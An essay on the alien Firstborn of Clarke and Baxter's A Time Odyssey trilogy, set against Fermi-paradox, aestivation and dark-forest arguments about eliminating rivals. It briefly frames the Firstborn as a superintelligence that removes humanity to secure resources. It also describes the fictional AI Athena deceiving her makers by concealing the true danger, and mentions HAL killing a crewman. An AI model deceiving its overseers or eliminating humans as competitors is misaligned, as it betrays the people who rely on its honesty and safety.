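# The Firstborn in Clarke and Baxter's A Time Odyssey as an image of a superintelligence that eliminates rivals

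## Where the idea came from, up to 2003

The Firstborn are the antagonists of *A Time Odyssey*, a trilogy of science fiction novels by Arthur C. Clarke and Stephen Baxter published between late 2003 and 2007. They are aliens, the first intelligent beings in the universe, and they destroy younger civilizations to stop them from using up energy that the Firstborn want to last. Some readers see in them a picture of a dangerous superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. An AI with a goal that stretched far into the future would have a similar reason to remove people, because they would be using matter and energy it needed, and a competitor is easiest to remove before it has grown. The comparison comes from these readers, not from Clarke and Baxter, and the named AIs in the novels side with humanity.

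Clarke and Baxter both brought older material to the trilogy. Clarke had been writing about an ancient alien race since *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Baxter had just finished three novels about why we see no sign of alien civilizations, a question scientists had debated for decades.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi, at lunch with colleagues at Los Alamos, asked where everybody was. He meant aliens. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" X* gives the figures that make this a puzzle: the Milky Way has between 100 and 400 billion stars and perhaps 6 billion Earth-like planets, and the universe is 13.8 billion years old, against 4.6 billion for the Solar System. Others should have had a long head start. Nor would they have needed fast ships. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, in *Xenology*, a magazine article from the 1980s, reports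 a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos in which a slowly growing sphere of settlements fills the whole galaxy within sixty million years. That is little more than one per cent of the age of the Earth. Yet we pick up no signals and find no ruins, and this mismatch is the Fermi paradox. (One proposed answer, that humanity may itself be the first intelligent species in the galaxy, goes by the name "Firstborn hypothesis" and has nothing to do with Clarke and Baxter's aliens.)

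The economist Robin Hanson gave the puzzle a new form. He sent part of a draft of *The Great Filter* (1996) to a mailing list, and people now cite the 1998 version. Hanson listed the steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads across space and visibly changes it: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, our own stage, and expansion. As far as we can see, nothing around any of the billion trillion stars in our past has completed all these steps. So at least one step must be far harder than it looks, and Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter.

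Our prospects depend on which step is the hard one. If it was, say, the origin of complex cells, we are already past it, but if the earlier steps were easy, something still ahead stops nearly everyone. Hanson therefore thought that a signal from another civilization would be bad news, since it would show that getting as far as we have is not so difficult.

Life on Earth passed each step in a few hundred million years, but Hanson argued that some steps could still have been near miracles. Suppose you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. You will almost always fail. But in the rare hours when you open all five, the fourth and fifth locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is ten times harder. Similarly, observers can look back only on a history in which life passed every step in time, so they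 cannot infer from its steady pace how hard the steps were.

Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) work through the arithmetic in their own *The Great Filter*. If nine biological steps, finding the right planet and avoiding self-destruction each have a chance of about one per cent, the product of the eleven factors is 10⁻²². The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so one would expect a single civilization. Hanson picked these factors to show that biology could account for the silence. Nobody has measured them, but they show that an empty sky can be explained without a race or a machine that destroys civilizations. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in biology, whereas such a race or machine would be a filter that still lies ahead of us.

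### Clarke's First-Born

In *2001* a black monolith appears among a band of starving hominids, and one of them soon learns to use a bone as a club. Clarke described the makers of the monoliths most fully in the prologue to *3001: The Final Odyssey* (1997), where he calls them the First-Born. They were creatures of flesh and blood who travelled the stars looking for company and saw intelligence emerge and die out on world after world. Having found "nothing more precious than Mind", they encouraged it wherever they could, like farmers who sowed, sometimes reaped, and sometimes, dispassionately, "had to weed". The science writer Matthew S. Williams reads this passage aloud in *The Firstborn Hypothesis*, an episode of his podcast.

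In *3001*, humanity itself faces weeding. Shortly after the wars of the twentieth century, the monolith at Jupiter sent a report on humanity to its superior, some 450 light-years away. The reply, an order to exterminate, arrives nine hundred years later. Monoliths multiply by the million and form two screens to block sunlight from Earth and its colonies. People survive only because they have infected the monoliths with a computer virus.

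The motive here is disapproval of how humanity has behaved. Seen from 450 light-years away and at its worst, it looks like a failed planting. Nobody wants its energy or fears its growth, and by this time the First-Born have written themselves into the fabric of space and time and are in effect immortal. The monoliths that set out to destroy humanity are machines, and Clarke hints that their makers have forgotten them, so the decision may come from equipment still running an old policy. They threaten a whole civilization, whereas HAL 9000, the famous AI of the series and the ship's computer that kills the astronaut Frank Poole in *2001*, is a danger only to its crew.

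Clarke's trilogy with Baxter keeps the name "Firstborn", without the hyphen, and the elder race's great age, but reverses its policy. In the Space Odyssey novels, the elder race cultivates minds and kills only when one has gone wrong. The Firstborn of *A Time Odyssey* kill as a rule, because a civilization that develops well will burn the most energy. The promise that led the elder race to help the hominids of *2001* would give these later Firstborn their reason to destroy them.

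### Destroyers of civilizations, from the Berserkers to Brin

The destroyer was a stock figure in science fiction long before this, and it was usually a machine. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces it back at least to Theodore Sturgeon's story "There Is No Defense" (1948), which features a doomsday weapon left over from an ancient war. Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories gave the idea its name. The first was "Fortress Ship", in the January 1963 issue of *If*, according to the encyclopedia's entry *Saberhagen, Fred*.

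Saberhagen's Berserkers are intelligent warships, some as big as asteroids, that repair themselves and build more of their kind. A species known only as the Builders made them at about the time of Earth's Old Stone Age to wipe out its enemy, the Red Race. The Builders either forgot to make themselves immune or lost the safeguard through a fault, and the machines killed them soon after the Red Race. The Berserkers then moved on across the galaxy, following what was left of their orders, which was to destroy all life. They gain nothing by this and do not seek energy from the worlds they burn. They would attack even a planet where only moss grew. As a picture of AI, the Berserkers illustrate the danger of a badly specified command, which has little in common with the Firstborn's calculation about rivals.

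The physicist Frank Tipler brought self-copying machines into the scientific debate around 1980. His argument concerned von Neumann probes, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who had studied self-replication in the abstract. Such a probe would reach a star, make copies from local material and send them on. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) sets out the reasoning that any capable species would build these probes because they are the cheapest way to explore a galaxy. Tipler concluded from their absence here that there are no other civilizations.

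The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 with a paper called "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) summarizes their argument. Probes that multiplied unchecked would by now be consuming a large share of the galaxy's raw material and would endanger their makers along with everyone else. Civilizations able to build such probes would realize this and choose not to. Sagan and Newman's conclusion depends on their assumption that the probes would copy themselves much faster than Tipler had assumed.

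Accounts differ on what Sagan and Newman thought cautious civilizations would do about reckless ones. Centauri Dreams and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) mention only that cautious civilizations would not build the probes. Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, writes that they would also try to destroy any other life that does not accept the same limits. If Berezin is right, the destroyer is a civilization, not a machine, and its motive is containment. It would spare a newcomer that keeps its own growth in check, whereas the Firstborn do not wait to find out whether a newcomer will.

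That policing is somewhat at odds with the rest of Sagan and Newman's outlook. Hanson quotes them as expecting every individual in a surviving civilization to have shed "territoriality and aggression". He thought this close to wishful thinking, because one civilization that kept its old habits would be enough to fill the sky. On the mailing list where Hanson was trying out his ideas, a correspondent, Hara Ra, gave the policing role to AIs, suggesting that they must be benevolent and able to "contain or eliminate ruthless systems", or everything would collapse. Hanson's reply, *Re: The Great Filter* (1996), did not take up the point about AIs, but said that a filter ahead of us would leave about one chance in 10²⁰ of ever starting a wave of colonization.

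Brin's "The Great Silence", a long review that also appeared in 1983, brought Saberhagen's machines into the scientific literature. In *Xenology*, his popular version of the review, Brin suggests two possible origins for "deadly probes". A civilization might release something like a Berserker by accident, or a "particularly paranoid" species might send out probes to prevent competition from arising anywhere. These probes would copy themselves, fill the galaxy, listen for new radio traffic and home in on it with bombs. Brin adds that it is too late for us to recall broadcasts we have already sent, such as *I Love Lucy*.

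Brin took the idea seriously despite its pulp origins. Most explanations of the silence require every civilization to behave the same way, such as by staying at home or destroying itself. Deadly probes need to arise only once to silence everyone else. For this reason, Ćirković reports in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Brin counted them as one of only two hypotheses that fully fit both what we observe and the requirement that an explanation admit no exceptions. Ćirković also notes that a civilization that built such probes on purpose would have to be the first technological civilization in the galaxy, or among the first. Presumably a later one would face neighbours too strong to destroy. The deliberate version of Brin's scenario therefore already contains a firstborn race that kills its successors.

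Brin's paranoid species has a similar motive to the trilogy's Firstborn, but not the same one. It fears what a rival might do to it, the same fear that Liu Cixin later built into the dark forest, while the Firstborn worry about how much energy a rival will use. Good evidence that a newcomer is peaceful might reassure a species that kills out of fear, but not the Firstborn, since peaceful civilizations use energy too. Fear is also the motive in Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), which the encyclopedia lists among the descendants of the Berserkers. Its planet-killing machines exist to remove potential threats to makers who may be long dead.

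Hanson could imagine probes that search out and destroy other life, but he did not see why any of them would stop there. If settling a system takes little effort, a killer probe that settles it gains a base for making more probes and denies its resources to competitors. The galaxy should then look thoroughly occupied, and it does not, which is a serious difficulty for Brin's scenario. The Firstborn's motive suggests at least the beginning of an answer, because a species that wants energy to last has some reason not to fill the galaxy with factories.

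### Baxter and the Manifold novels

Baxter was already writing about the Fermi paradox when the collaboration began. In his Xeelee novels, which began with *Raft* in 1991, people spread into a universe dominated by a far older species that stands in their way. He and Clarke had also already written *The Light of Other Days* (2000) together.

The three Manifold books, *Time* (1999), *Space* (2000) and *Origin* (2001), are alternate histories rather than one continuous story. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Baxter, Stephen* describes them as exploring, "almost frenziedly", what the Fermi paradox might imply. Baxter also worked on the paradox outside fiction. In 2001 he proposed the planetarium hypothesis, that a civilization able to control matter and energy on the scale of a galaxy has made the universe look empty to us.

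*Time* is the volume most relevant to the Firstborn, because it starts from the far future that they are trying to provide for. Matter has decayed, and the last descendants of humanity live on in a computing medium that loses nothing. They can go on thinking forever, but nothing new will ever reach them, and eventually they will have had every possible thought. Some of them decide that things should not have ended this way, and reach back to change the early twenty-first century. Like the Firstborn, they have a cosmic problem and the power to interfere with younger minds, but they are changing their own past and no rival is involved.

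According to the encyclopedia, the Manifold books reach no final answer to the paradox that humans could understand, though some higher entity, for whom we are repeated runs of an experiment, may have one. By contrast, the elders in the trilogy that Baxter began with Clarke two years after *Origin* have a motive that a human reader can follow.

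## What the three novels say about the Firstborn, 2003 to 2007

Clarke and Baxter state this motive only near the end of the first novel, *Time's Eye*, in a chapter told from the Firstborn's point of view. No human character in the trilogy meets one of them. People learn about the Firstborn from the devices they send and the damage they do.

Sources date *Time's Eye* to either 2003 or 2004. It carries a 2003 copyright, and Penguin Random House's catalogue lists an edition of 16 December 2003. But the Publishers Weekly review dates the American hardback to 13 January, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives 2004. *Sunstorm* followed in March 2005 and *Firstborn* in December 2007.

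### Mir and the Eyes

In June 2037 Bisesa Dutt, a British Army lieutenant, is flying in a UN helicopter over the border between Pakistan and Afghanistan when the land below changes. The Firstborn have made a patchwork copy of the Earth, with ground, animals and people from some two million years of its history. A cosmonaut stranded there names it Mir, which means both "peace" and "world" in Russian. Bisesa and her crew join British soldiers from 1885 and the army of Alexander the Great, and together they defend Babylon against Genghis Khan. The Firstborn take no side in this war, which fills most of the book. The original Earth continues as before, because Mir lies in a separate universe.

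Silver spheres called Eyes hang in the air all over Mir. In the opening chapter, which Worlds Without End reproduces on its *Time's Eye* page, an ape-like human ancestor called Seeker finds one about the size of her head. She sees her own eyes reflected in it and dimly feels that it is looking back at her. The scene recalls the hominids and the monolith of *2001*. People later discover that weapons leave no mark on an Eye and that its circumference is exactly three times its diameter, rather than pi times. According to a line collected in Goodreads' *Time's Eye Quotes*, there is really only one Eye, "though it had many projections into spacetime", which becomes important in the third book.

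The Eyes act as well as observe. The largest, in a temple in Babylon, sends out a radio signal, and after years of Bisesa's pleading it returns her to London. Another makes Seeker and her daughter Grasper behave strangely, as if it were experimenting on them. Afterwards Grasper can imagine a future in which her kind competes successfully with humans. This is an odd result for the Firstborn to bring about, since they eliminate competitors, though on Mir it may do them no harm.

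The Firstborn's reason for building Mir is less clear than their reason for killing. In Penguin Random House's *An interview with Stephen Baxter, co-author of SUNSTORM* (2005), Baxter said they are "regretfully inspecting our history, just before they torch it", and the word "regretfully" rules out hatred. Some readers go further than Baxter and take Mir for an archive, a record of a species made before its destruction. It would be a poor archive, because in the third novel Mir's universe turns out to have only about five hundred years left. The critic David Langford, in *Random Reading 10*, could find no gain for the Firstborn beyond "the joy of voyeurism".

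### A planet thrown into the Sun

*Sunstorm* opens with Bisesa back in London on the day a solar eruption knocks out most of the world's electronics. A young physicist, Eugene Mangles, calculates that a far larger one will follow on 20 April 2042 and sterilize the Earth. (Baxter told Penguin Random House that he and Clarke chose the date because a solar eclipse really will occur that day.) Mangles then finds the cause. According to Kirkus Reviews, a giant planet hit the Sun in 4 BC and left it unstable, and someone had deliberately sent the planet from the direction of the constellation Aquila.

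In 4 BC nobody on Earth had a steam engine, let alone a radio, and the Firstborn must have made their decision even earlier, because the planet first had to cross interstellar space. They cannot have been reacting to humanity's use of energy. They acted on a forecast, unlike the probes that David Brin imagined in the 1980s, which would wait for a radio signal before attacking. The Firstborn could make such a forecast because, according to the publisher's synopsis of *Time's Eye*, they had been watching the Earth for eons.

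Langford asks why the Firstborn did not drop a modest asteroid on the Earth in, say, 1900. He compares their method to that of a film villain who locks his victim in a cellar that fills with water from a dripping tap. The complaint is fair, because the slow method let humanity reach the Moon and Mars before the sunstorm, and the first eruption gave nearly five years' warning. Moving a giant planet between stars is also extravagant for a species that is careful with energy. One possible defence is that an asteroid in 1900 might have left survivors who could start again, while the sunstorm would scour the whole Earth and threaten people on Mars as well.

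In response, humanity builds a shield as wide as a planet at the L1 point, between the Earth and the Sun, where an object can keep pace with the Earth. Nearly every country contributes, but China does not. Large cities also build domes because the shield cannot stop all the radiation. Many people die, but the Earth survives.

### The Q-bomb and the loss of Mars

The Firstborn try again in the third novel, *Firstborn*. In 2064 an approaching object destroys a monitoring station in deep space, and its course will bring it to Earth in 2072, according to the *Library Journal* review reprinted by OverDrive. Scientists call it a Q-bomb, or quantum bomb. It encloses its target in a small universe, where space then expands faster and faster until it tears every structure apart. This is a miniature version of the Big Rip, one possible end of our own universe. According to the Kirkus review, the bomb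 runs on dark energy, physicists' name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the real universe. Neither fusion warheads nor asteroids steered into its path stop it.

By now people know that they are not the first victims. Researchers at the Martian north pole have found an Eye held in a gravitational trap, built billions of years ago by Martians whom the Firstborn wiped out. The Firstborn also almost sterilized an inhabited planet among the nearby stars. That planet received a signal that people sent into space in 2042, carrying copies of three AIs in case the shield failed. The planet's last inhabitant has since helped one of the AIs, Athena, return by the same route. If her signal travelled at the speed of light and made the round trip in under thirty years, the planet is less than fifteen light-years away.

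Intelligent life is therefore common in Clarke and Baxter's universe. It arose twice around the Sun and at least once more close by, so the steps that Robin Hanson suspected were nearly impossible must be fairly easy here, and the Firstborn are the Great Filter instead.

Athena proposes a way to save the Earth. Mir's universe has its own Mars, still covered in oceans, where a single Martian survives beside another trapped Eye. People on Mir dig geometric trenches in the North American ice cap, fill them with oil and set them alight. The Martian sees the pattern, understands it and crushes the Eye. Because all Eyes are projections of one, the Firstborn's weapon in our universe also responds, turning from the Earth towards Mars, which is lost. Goodreads' *Firstborn Quotes* includes a line in which the bomb is "already looking ahead" to its new destination.

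Langford found this close to magic, in that someone addresses the right incantation to the right god and the menace goes away. It resembles the end of Clarke's *3001*, where people defeat the monoliths with a computer virus. In both books humanity survives because a machine carrying out the elder race's policy reacts in a way that people can exploit, not because they persuade the elder race of anything.

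In the last pages, Bisesa and her daughter Myra escape the dying Mars to another world, where a portal opens and Myra's daughter Charlotte invites them through. Charlotte comes from a future in which people call themselves the Lastborn and are at war with the Firstborn. The Lastborn may have allies, perhaps even a faction of the Firstborn, but the book ends there. The publisher billed it as the conclusion of the series, although Baxter had said in 2005 that he and Clarke had outlines for more books. Clarke died in March 2008, and no fourth volume has appeared.

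### The motive in detail

A chapter near the end of *Time's Eye* gives the history of the Firstborn. They arose early in the life of the universe, on a planet of a bright star that burned out quickly. They took the star's death as the beginning of the heat death, the far-future state in which no usable energy differences remain. They resolved to stop anything that might hasten it, so they look for species developing advanced technology and stop them before they consume too much.

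A passage in *Firstborn*, also quoted on Goodreads, explains that the Firstborn are short of usable energy. The universe holds plenty of energy, but most of it is at equilibrium and can do no work, just as the water in a level pond cannot turn a water-wheel. Life depends on the small usable part, which the novel calls "exergy", a term from engineering. A civilization that runs on starlight or fusion irreversibly turns exergy into waste heat. According to summaries of *Sunstorm*, the Firstborn also expect younger species to waste still more by fighting wars.

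Summaries of the trilogy disagree about how the Firstborn expect the universe to end. It is heat death in summaries of the first two novels and the Big Rip in summaries of the third. The difference affects the argument for eliminating rivals. Heat death comes when usable energy runs out, so every additional user brings it nearer. The Big Rip would come on a date set by the expansion of space, however little energy anyone had used, and the supply would only have to last until then.

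The other disagreement, over whether the Firstborn have reason to stop every civilization or only some, follows from this one. If every user shortens the future, they have a reason to stop all of them. If the supply only has to last until a fixed date, it can support some number of civilizations. Summaries of *Firstborn* take this second view, saying that the Firstborn have calculated a limit and kill to keep the total below it. In principle, a species could then hope for a place within the limit. But the trilogy shows no civilization that the Firstborn have chosen to spare. They destroyed the Martians billions of years before humanity existed, so any limit must be very low, or the Firstborn kill before it is reached.

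The Firstborn plainly want the energy for themselves, but the books also leave some doubt about whether it is only for them. In *Time's Eye* they worry about the end of intelligent life in general, and one sentence in the third novel suggests that they "probably believed that in their universal cauterization they were being benevolent". On this reading, they sacrifice many young species so that mind of some kind, in practice mostly their own, can last as long as possible. The word "probably" marks this as a guess, and no character in the novels can ask them.

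### What kind of beings they are

The Firstborn began as living creatures on a planet. The novels do not settle whether they still have bodies billions of years later or have become machines or something stranger. Humanity encounters only their equipment: the Eyes, a redirected planet and a bomb. Apart from the Firstborn's biological origin, the novels offer no evidence for or against reading them as an artificial intelligence.

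The elder race in Clarke's Space Odyssey novels gave up its bodies, but this may not be true of the Firstborn. In his introduction to *Time's Eye*, Clarke called the new series neither a prequel nor a sequel but an "orthoquel", a word he made up for a story that runs at right angles to the old one. Langford follows him and reads the trilogy as an alternate world in which the intelligences that helped humanity in *2001* decide from the outset to eliminate it. On that reading, the earlier novels are not evidence about the Firstborn. Publicity for the books is less careful. The Random House page for *Firstborn* calls these aliens the builders of the monolith in *2001*, and a *Publishers Weekly* review reprinted by Apple Books places *Sunstorm* "in the same universe".

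The Firstborn may not all agree. Eyes repeatedly carry Bisesa where she needs to be, though she doesn't know how to operate them, and one takes her home as she wished. Langford suspects that a friendlier faction is responsible, but also that Clarke and Baxter simply found it convenient.

### Aristotle, Thales and Athena

The trilogy's advanced AIs are on the human side. Baxter called three of them, Aristotle, Thales and Athena, "global minds". When an interviewer for Penguin Random House contrasted them with HAL, Baxter replied that they and the talking phones of *Time's Eye* were HAL's "remote cousins".

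Athena, the intelligence built into the shield, most resembles HAL. Her first words, telling Colonel Bud Tooke that she is ready for her first lesson, echo his. Soon after waking, she works out that the sunstorm will be worse than her makers believe. In a sentence quoted in Goodreads' *Sunstorm Quotes*, the "newborn Athena" immediately faces a dilemma, because she now knows far more about the future than they do. She keeps part of what she knows to herself, afraid that people would despair and stop building. Athena chooses to conceal the truth, whereas HAL broke down because his orders forced him to hide the mission's purpose from his crew. She then risks herself to make the shield work. Shortly before she expects to lose consciousness, she tells Tooke that she has always had the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, which is close to what HAL says while an astronaut is shutting him down.

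Athena and the Firstborn can both see further ahead than humanity, and both act on what they see without asking. Athena uses her foresight to keep people alive, although that includes deceiving them. The Firstborn would have little reason to treat her differently from her makers, since a thinking machine uses up exergy too.

### The reviews

Reviewers liked the engineering more than the aliens. Langford thought *Sunstorm* was the strongest of the three because its threat rests on solid science and its countermeasure is believable. Christian Sauvé, in *Time Odyssey 2*, enjoyed the construction of the shield but saw the Firstborn as a device to start the plot. *Booklist* gave the third novel a starred review.

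Few reviewers took the motive seriously. The Kirkus review of *Sunstorm* introduced it with "get this" before saying that the aliens want to remove us because we will probably use up the galaxy's energy too quickly. The Kirkus review of the third book, *Firstborn*, was vaguer, saying that the Firstborn clear away intelligent life so that they can do "whatever it is they want to do" billions of years from now. Publishers Weekly's review of the same book said that they attack "any species that might become a rival", which is accurate if "rival" means a competitor for energy rather than a threat to their safety.

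In a 2019 Goodreads review of *Sunstorm*, the novelist K.A. Ashcomb asks whether a species may annihilate others to protect the universe and itself. She writes that most people would say no, but that people kill ants that get into the house and destroy ecosystems to build roads, and would do what the Firstborn do if they thought it necessary. She adds that the victims, ants included, have every right to defend themselves.

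## Does it pay to destroy newcomers? Arguments from 2008 to 2026

The Firstborn kill to save energy, so whether they gain anything depends on how much energy a young civilization would use. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while the Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 19 trillion times as much. Steady growth would close that gap in a very short time compared with the life of a star. At 2 per cent a year, our use would double every 35 years and match the Sun's output after ln(1.9 × 10¹³) ÷ ln(1.02) years, or roughly 1,500. At 1 per cent a year, it would take about 3,100 years.

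Growth like this soon meets a limit. Berezin cites Isaac Asimov's calculation that people multiplying at the rate of his day would have to fill the observable universe within 4,200 years. They could not spread that fast, because even at close to the speed of light, spreading through the galaxy takes 100,000 years, and spreading through our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, takes 500 million. Still, a civilization that kept growing would want other stars soon after outgrowing its own.

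Given these figures, anyone trying to save energy would strike early. A weapon moving at one per cent of the speed of light needs 1,500 years to cross fifteen light-years. If the Firstborn waited for a radio signal before launching one, their target might have the power of a star by the time the weapon arrived. So the Firstborn have to act on a forecast, as they did when they threw a planet at the Sun.

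The weapon uses energy too, though. A planet with Jupiter's mass moving at that speed carries about 8.5 × 10³⁹ joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 700,000 years. Humanity's total use over the 1,500 years of growth would equal only about fifty years of the Sun's output, because nearly all of it would come at the end. So the attack saves energy only if the victim would otherwise have used a star's whole output for most of a million years or spread to many stars, which the Firstborn may well expect.

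A more serious objection is that stars waste their energy whether or not anyone captures it. A civilization that runs on sunlight uses energy that would otherwise have spread through space until it was too thin to use. If the Firstborn killed every newcomer in the galaxy, its stars would still go on burning. A species that wanted energy to last would do better to control the stars, either gathering their light or taking them apart and storing the hydrogen. Newcomers make a real difference only when they use fuel that would otherwise have lasted, such as the hydrogen in a giant planet.

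The Firstborn have one good answer to this. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into radiation over its lifetime. A species that could convert matter completely into energy would therefore lose little by letting the stars shine. It would still worry about a newcomer with the same ability, because the newcomer could use up a star's mass as well as its light.

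But such a species would suffer larger losses from the expansion of the universe, which is carrying most matter out of reach forever. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization could at best multiply the mass of its supercluster by about 2,700 if it fetched matter from outside before that happened. The work would be visible from far away, and astronomers see no sign of it. The Firstborn don't attempt it either, as far as the trilogy shows.

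### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković focused mainly on a different reason for saving. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. The coldest thing available everywhere is the cosmic background radiation, now at about 3 kelvin. It will cool for about 1.4 trillion years, then level off near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule used then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now.

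A computer can avoid most erasing by running reversibly, which means keeping its intermediate results and then undoing the steps that produced them. But it must still correct errors and clear memory, so every civilization eventually has to spend energy on erasing. One that values thinking, or anything else computers can do, should therefore collect its materials early and then sleep until the universe is colder. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth alone, used late, would support more computation than the whole observable universe would if used today. According to the aestivation hypothesis, named after the biological term for sleeping through a hot summer, we see no old civilizations because they are already sleeping.

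A sleeper needs guards because latecomers may take over its domain while it sleeps. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave behind machines that stop young civilizations from lowering the domain's value, for instance by banning the launch of self-copying probes. This motive is stronger than any in the novels, because each joule that a newcomer uses for computing today would deprive the sleeper of 10³⁰ times as much computing later.

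The same factor also gives the newcomer an excellent reason to wait. A tiny share of the stock, used late, would be worth more to it than everything it could burn now, so the two could reach an agreement. The guards in the hypothesis restrain newcomers rather than exterminate them. The paper mentions that preventing young civilizations from emerging would be the simplest policy, but adds that our own existence rules it out. If the Firstborn believe they are benevolent, they should at least have considered asking humanity to wait.

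Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept the formula but deny that it gives a reason to wait. Erasing a bit takes kT ln 2 joules at the background temperature only if the waste heat has to go into the background radiation, but it can go into anything that has not yet reached equilibrium. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasing and put the disorder into the colder body until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far from equilibrium the two bodies were at the start, not on the temperature of deep space.

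The resource a civilization uses up is therefore negentropy, a measure of distance from equilibrium closely related to the "exergy" of the novels. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whether today or in a trillion years. The universe is full of hot stars and cold gas, so plenty of negentropy is available now. Waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature.

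Bennett and colleagues show that an active civilization can benefit from the cooling of the universe even before that point. It can build a large empty box that traps background radiation at today's temperature. As the space outside cools, the box becomes a source of usable energy. Such boxes need walls, so a civilization gains from seizing even cold, inert matter that would otherwise be worthless to it. Both sides in this exchange use simplified physics. Bennett and colleagues warn that the real background radiation may not behave like the endless heat sink in their model, which could undermine both arguments.

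If they are right, the Firstborn still have a finite stock to protect, but a newcomer's consumption deprives them only of what it uses, without the factor of 10³⁰. Their best policy would be to take over all the matter within reach. Newcomers would then have nowhere to arise, and the Firstborn would not need to hunt them. Instead, the Firstborn leave planets and stars unused for billions of years and destroy whoever begins to use them, which is hard to defend as a way of saving energy.

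### Fear in the dark forest

Fear gives a better reason to attack a neighbour that has done no harm. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) takes as axioms that survival is a civilization's first need and that civilizations keep growing while the matter in the universe stays constant. Neither of two distant civilizations can be sure of the other's intentions, or of what the other believes about its own, a problem Liu calls the chain of suspicion. A weak civilization can also become a strong one in less time than messages take to pass between them, which he calls a technological explosion. It therefore seems safest for a civilization to stay silent and destroy any other it finds, like a hunter in a dark forest.

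Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, describe a civilization that would routinely see newcomers grow suddenly. Its people live on ships travelling so close to the speed of light that time aboard passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside. They can cross the galaxy within a lifetime, but humanity's 1,500 years of growth would take less than two months for them. Their ships are also easy to destroy, so Reiss and Feng think such a civilization would have a strong motive for dark-forest behaviour.

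A strike is worthwhile if the expected loss it averts is greater than the value of the resources it uses plus the expected loss from revealing your position. For example, a strike might cut the chance that a neighbour will destroy you from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but its flash would give away your position. If survival matters far more than the resources used, the strike is worthwhile only if the risk from whoever sees the flash is below 4 per cent.

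Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, derived exact conditions for two civilizations that have found each other, and checked the proofs with the software Lean. Liu's two axioms alone are compatible with peace if, for example, the two sides can verify each other's intentions or strikes nearly always fail. Ou therefore added the assumptions that nobody can enforce agreements, intentions cannot be verified, messages are slow, technology can leap ahead, and striking first can help.

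Let q be the chance that a strike succeeds and r the chance that the other side will strike. If you wait, you die with probability rq. If you strike, you miss with probability 1 − q and the other side shoots back, so you die with probability (1 − q)q. Leaving aside the cost of the weapon, you should strike when r is greater than 1 − q. With weapons that work nine times in ten, the chance of attack must exceed 10 per cent to justify striking, and with weapons that work half the time, it must exceed 50 per cent. Valuing survival more highly does not lower this threshold, because striking can also get you killed.

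The two sides may settle into mutual restraint or mutual attack. Restraint is better for both, but attack is the safer choice when q, the probability that a strike succeeds, exceeds (1 − π)/2, where π is the share of civilizations that would strike in any case. If that share is one in ten, attack is safer only when strikes succeed more than 45 per cent of the time. Ou's case for hiding requires only that some civilizations are hostile and that broadcasting makes discovery more likely, so Liu's argument for silence is stronger than his argument for attacking.

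Ou also ran two simulations. In the first, civilizations inherited their strategies from survivors. At the standard settings, striking died out even though 70 per cent of strikes succeeded, because most victims had not yet found their attacker and killing them removed little danger. In the second, civilizations grew and reasoned about the risks. Those that were not hostile by nature struck 68 per cent of the neighbours they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. Removing hostile civilizations hardly changed the overall rate of striking, but the rate fell almost to nothing when each strike took a hundred times more resources. Ou chose the settings and presents the results only as an illustration. They still resemble the Firstborn's behaviour, in that the strong destroy the young because doing so takes almost none of their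 resources.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the question and found that ten assume throughout that the players know who else is there. This assumption helps explain why the treatments disagree. By Dam's account, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) applied a two-player game from the Cold War to first contact and found that fear could lead to war. Jebari and Asker (2024) argued that one visible neighbour suggests that there are many hidden ones and that something keeps them all from attacking. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, include games in which, as Dam describes them, an outsider immediately destroys any civilization whose position becomes known.

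Dam asks how likely a hidden party must be to intervene before that possibility can undermine the case for striking. Let m be the extra time striking gives you if no hidden party acts, n the number of later time steps you care about, and a the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks you. Striking is the better choice, whatever else you believe, only if the probability that a hidden party acts is at most m/(m + a(n − 1)).

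In Dam's example the neighbour is certain to attack in every later step, and a is 0.9. Over two later steps, striking raises your expected survival from 1.91 steps to 2.63, and the threshold is 44.5 per cent. Over two hundred steps the threshold falls to 3.9 per cent, partly because Dam allows a hidden party to be a helper who makes your survival almost certain. That fall is awkward for anyone who plans as far ahead as the Firstborn do. The threshold stays below one half in every case. Dam still does not recommend peace, because the same limit applies to a case for restraint that ignores hidden parties.

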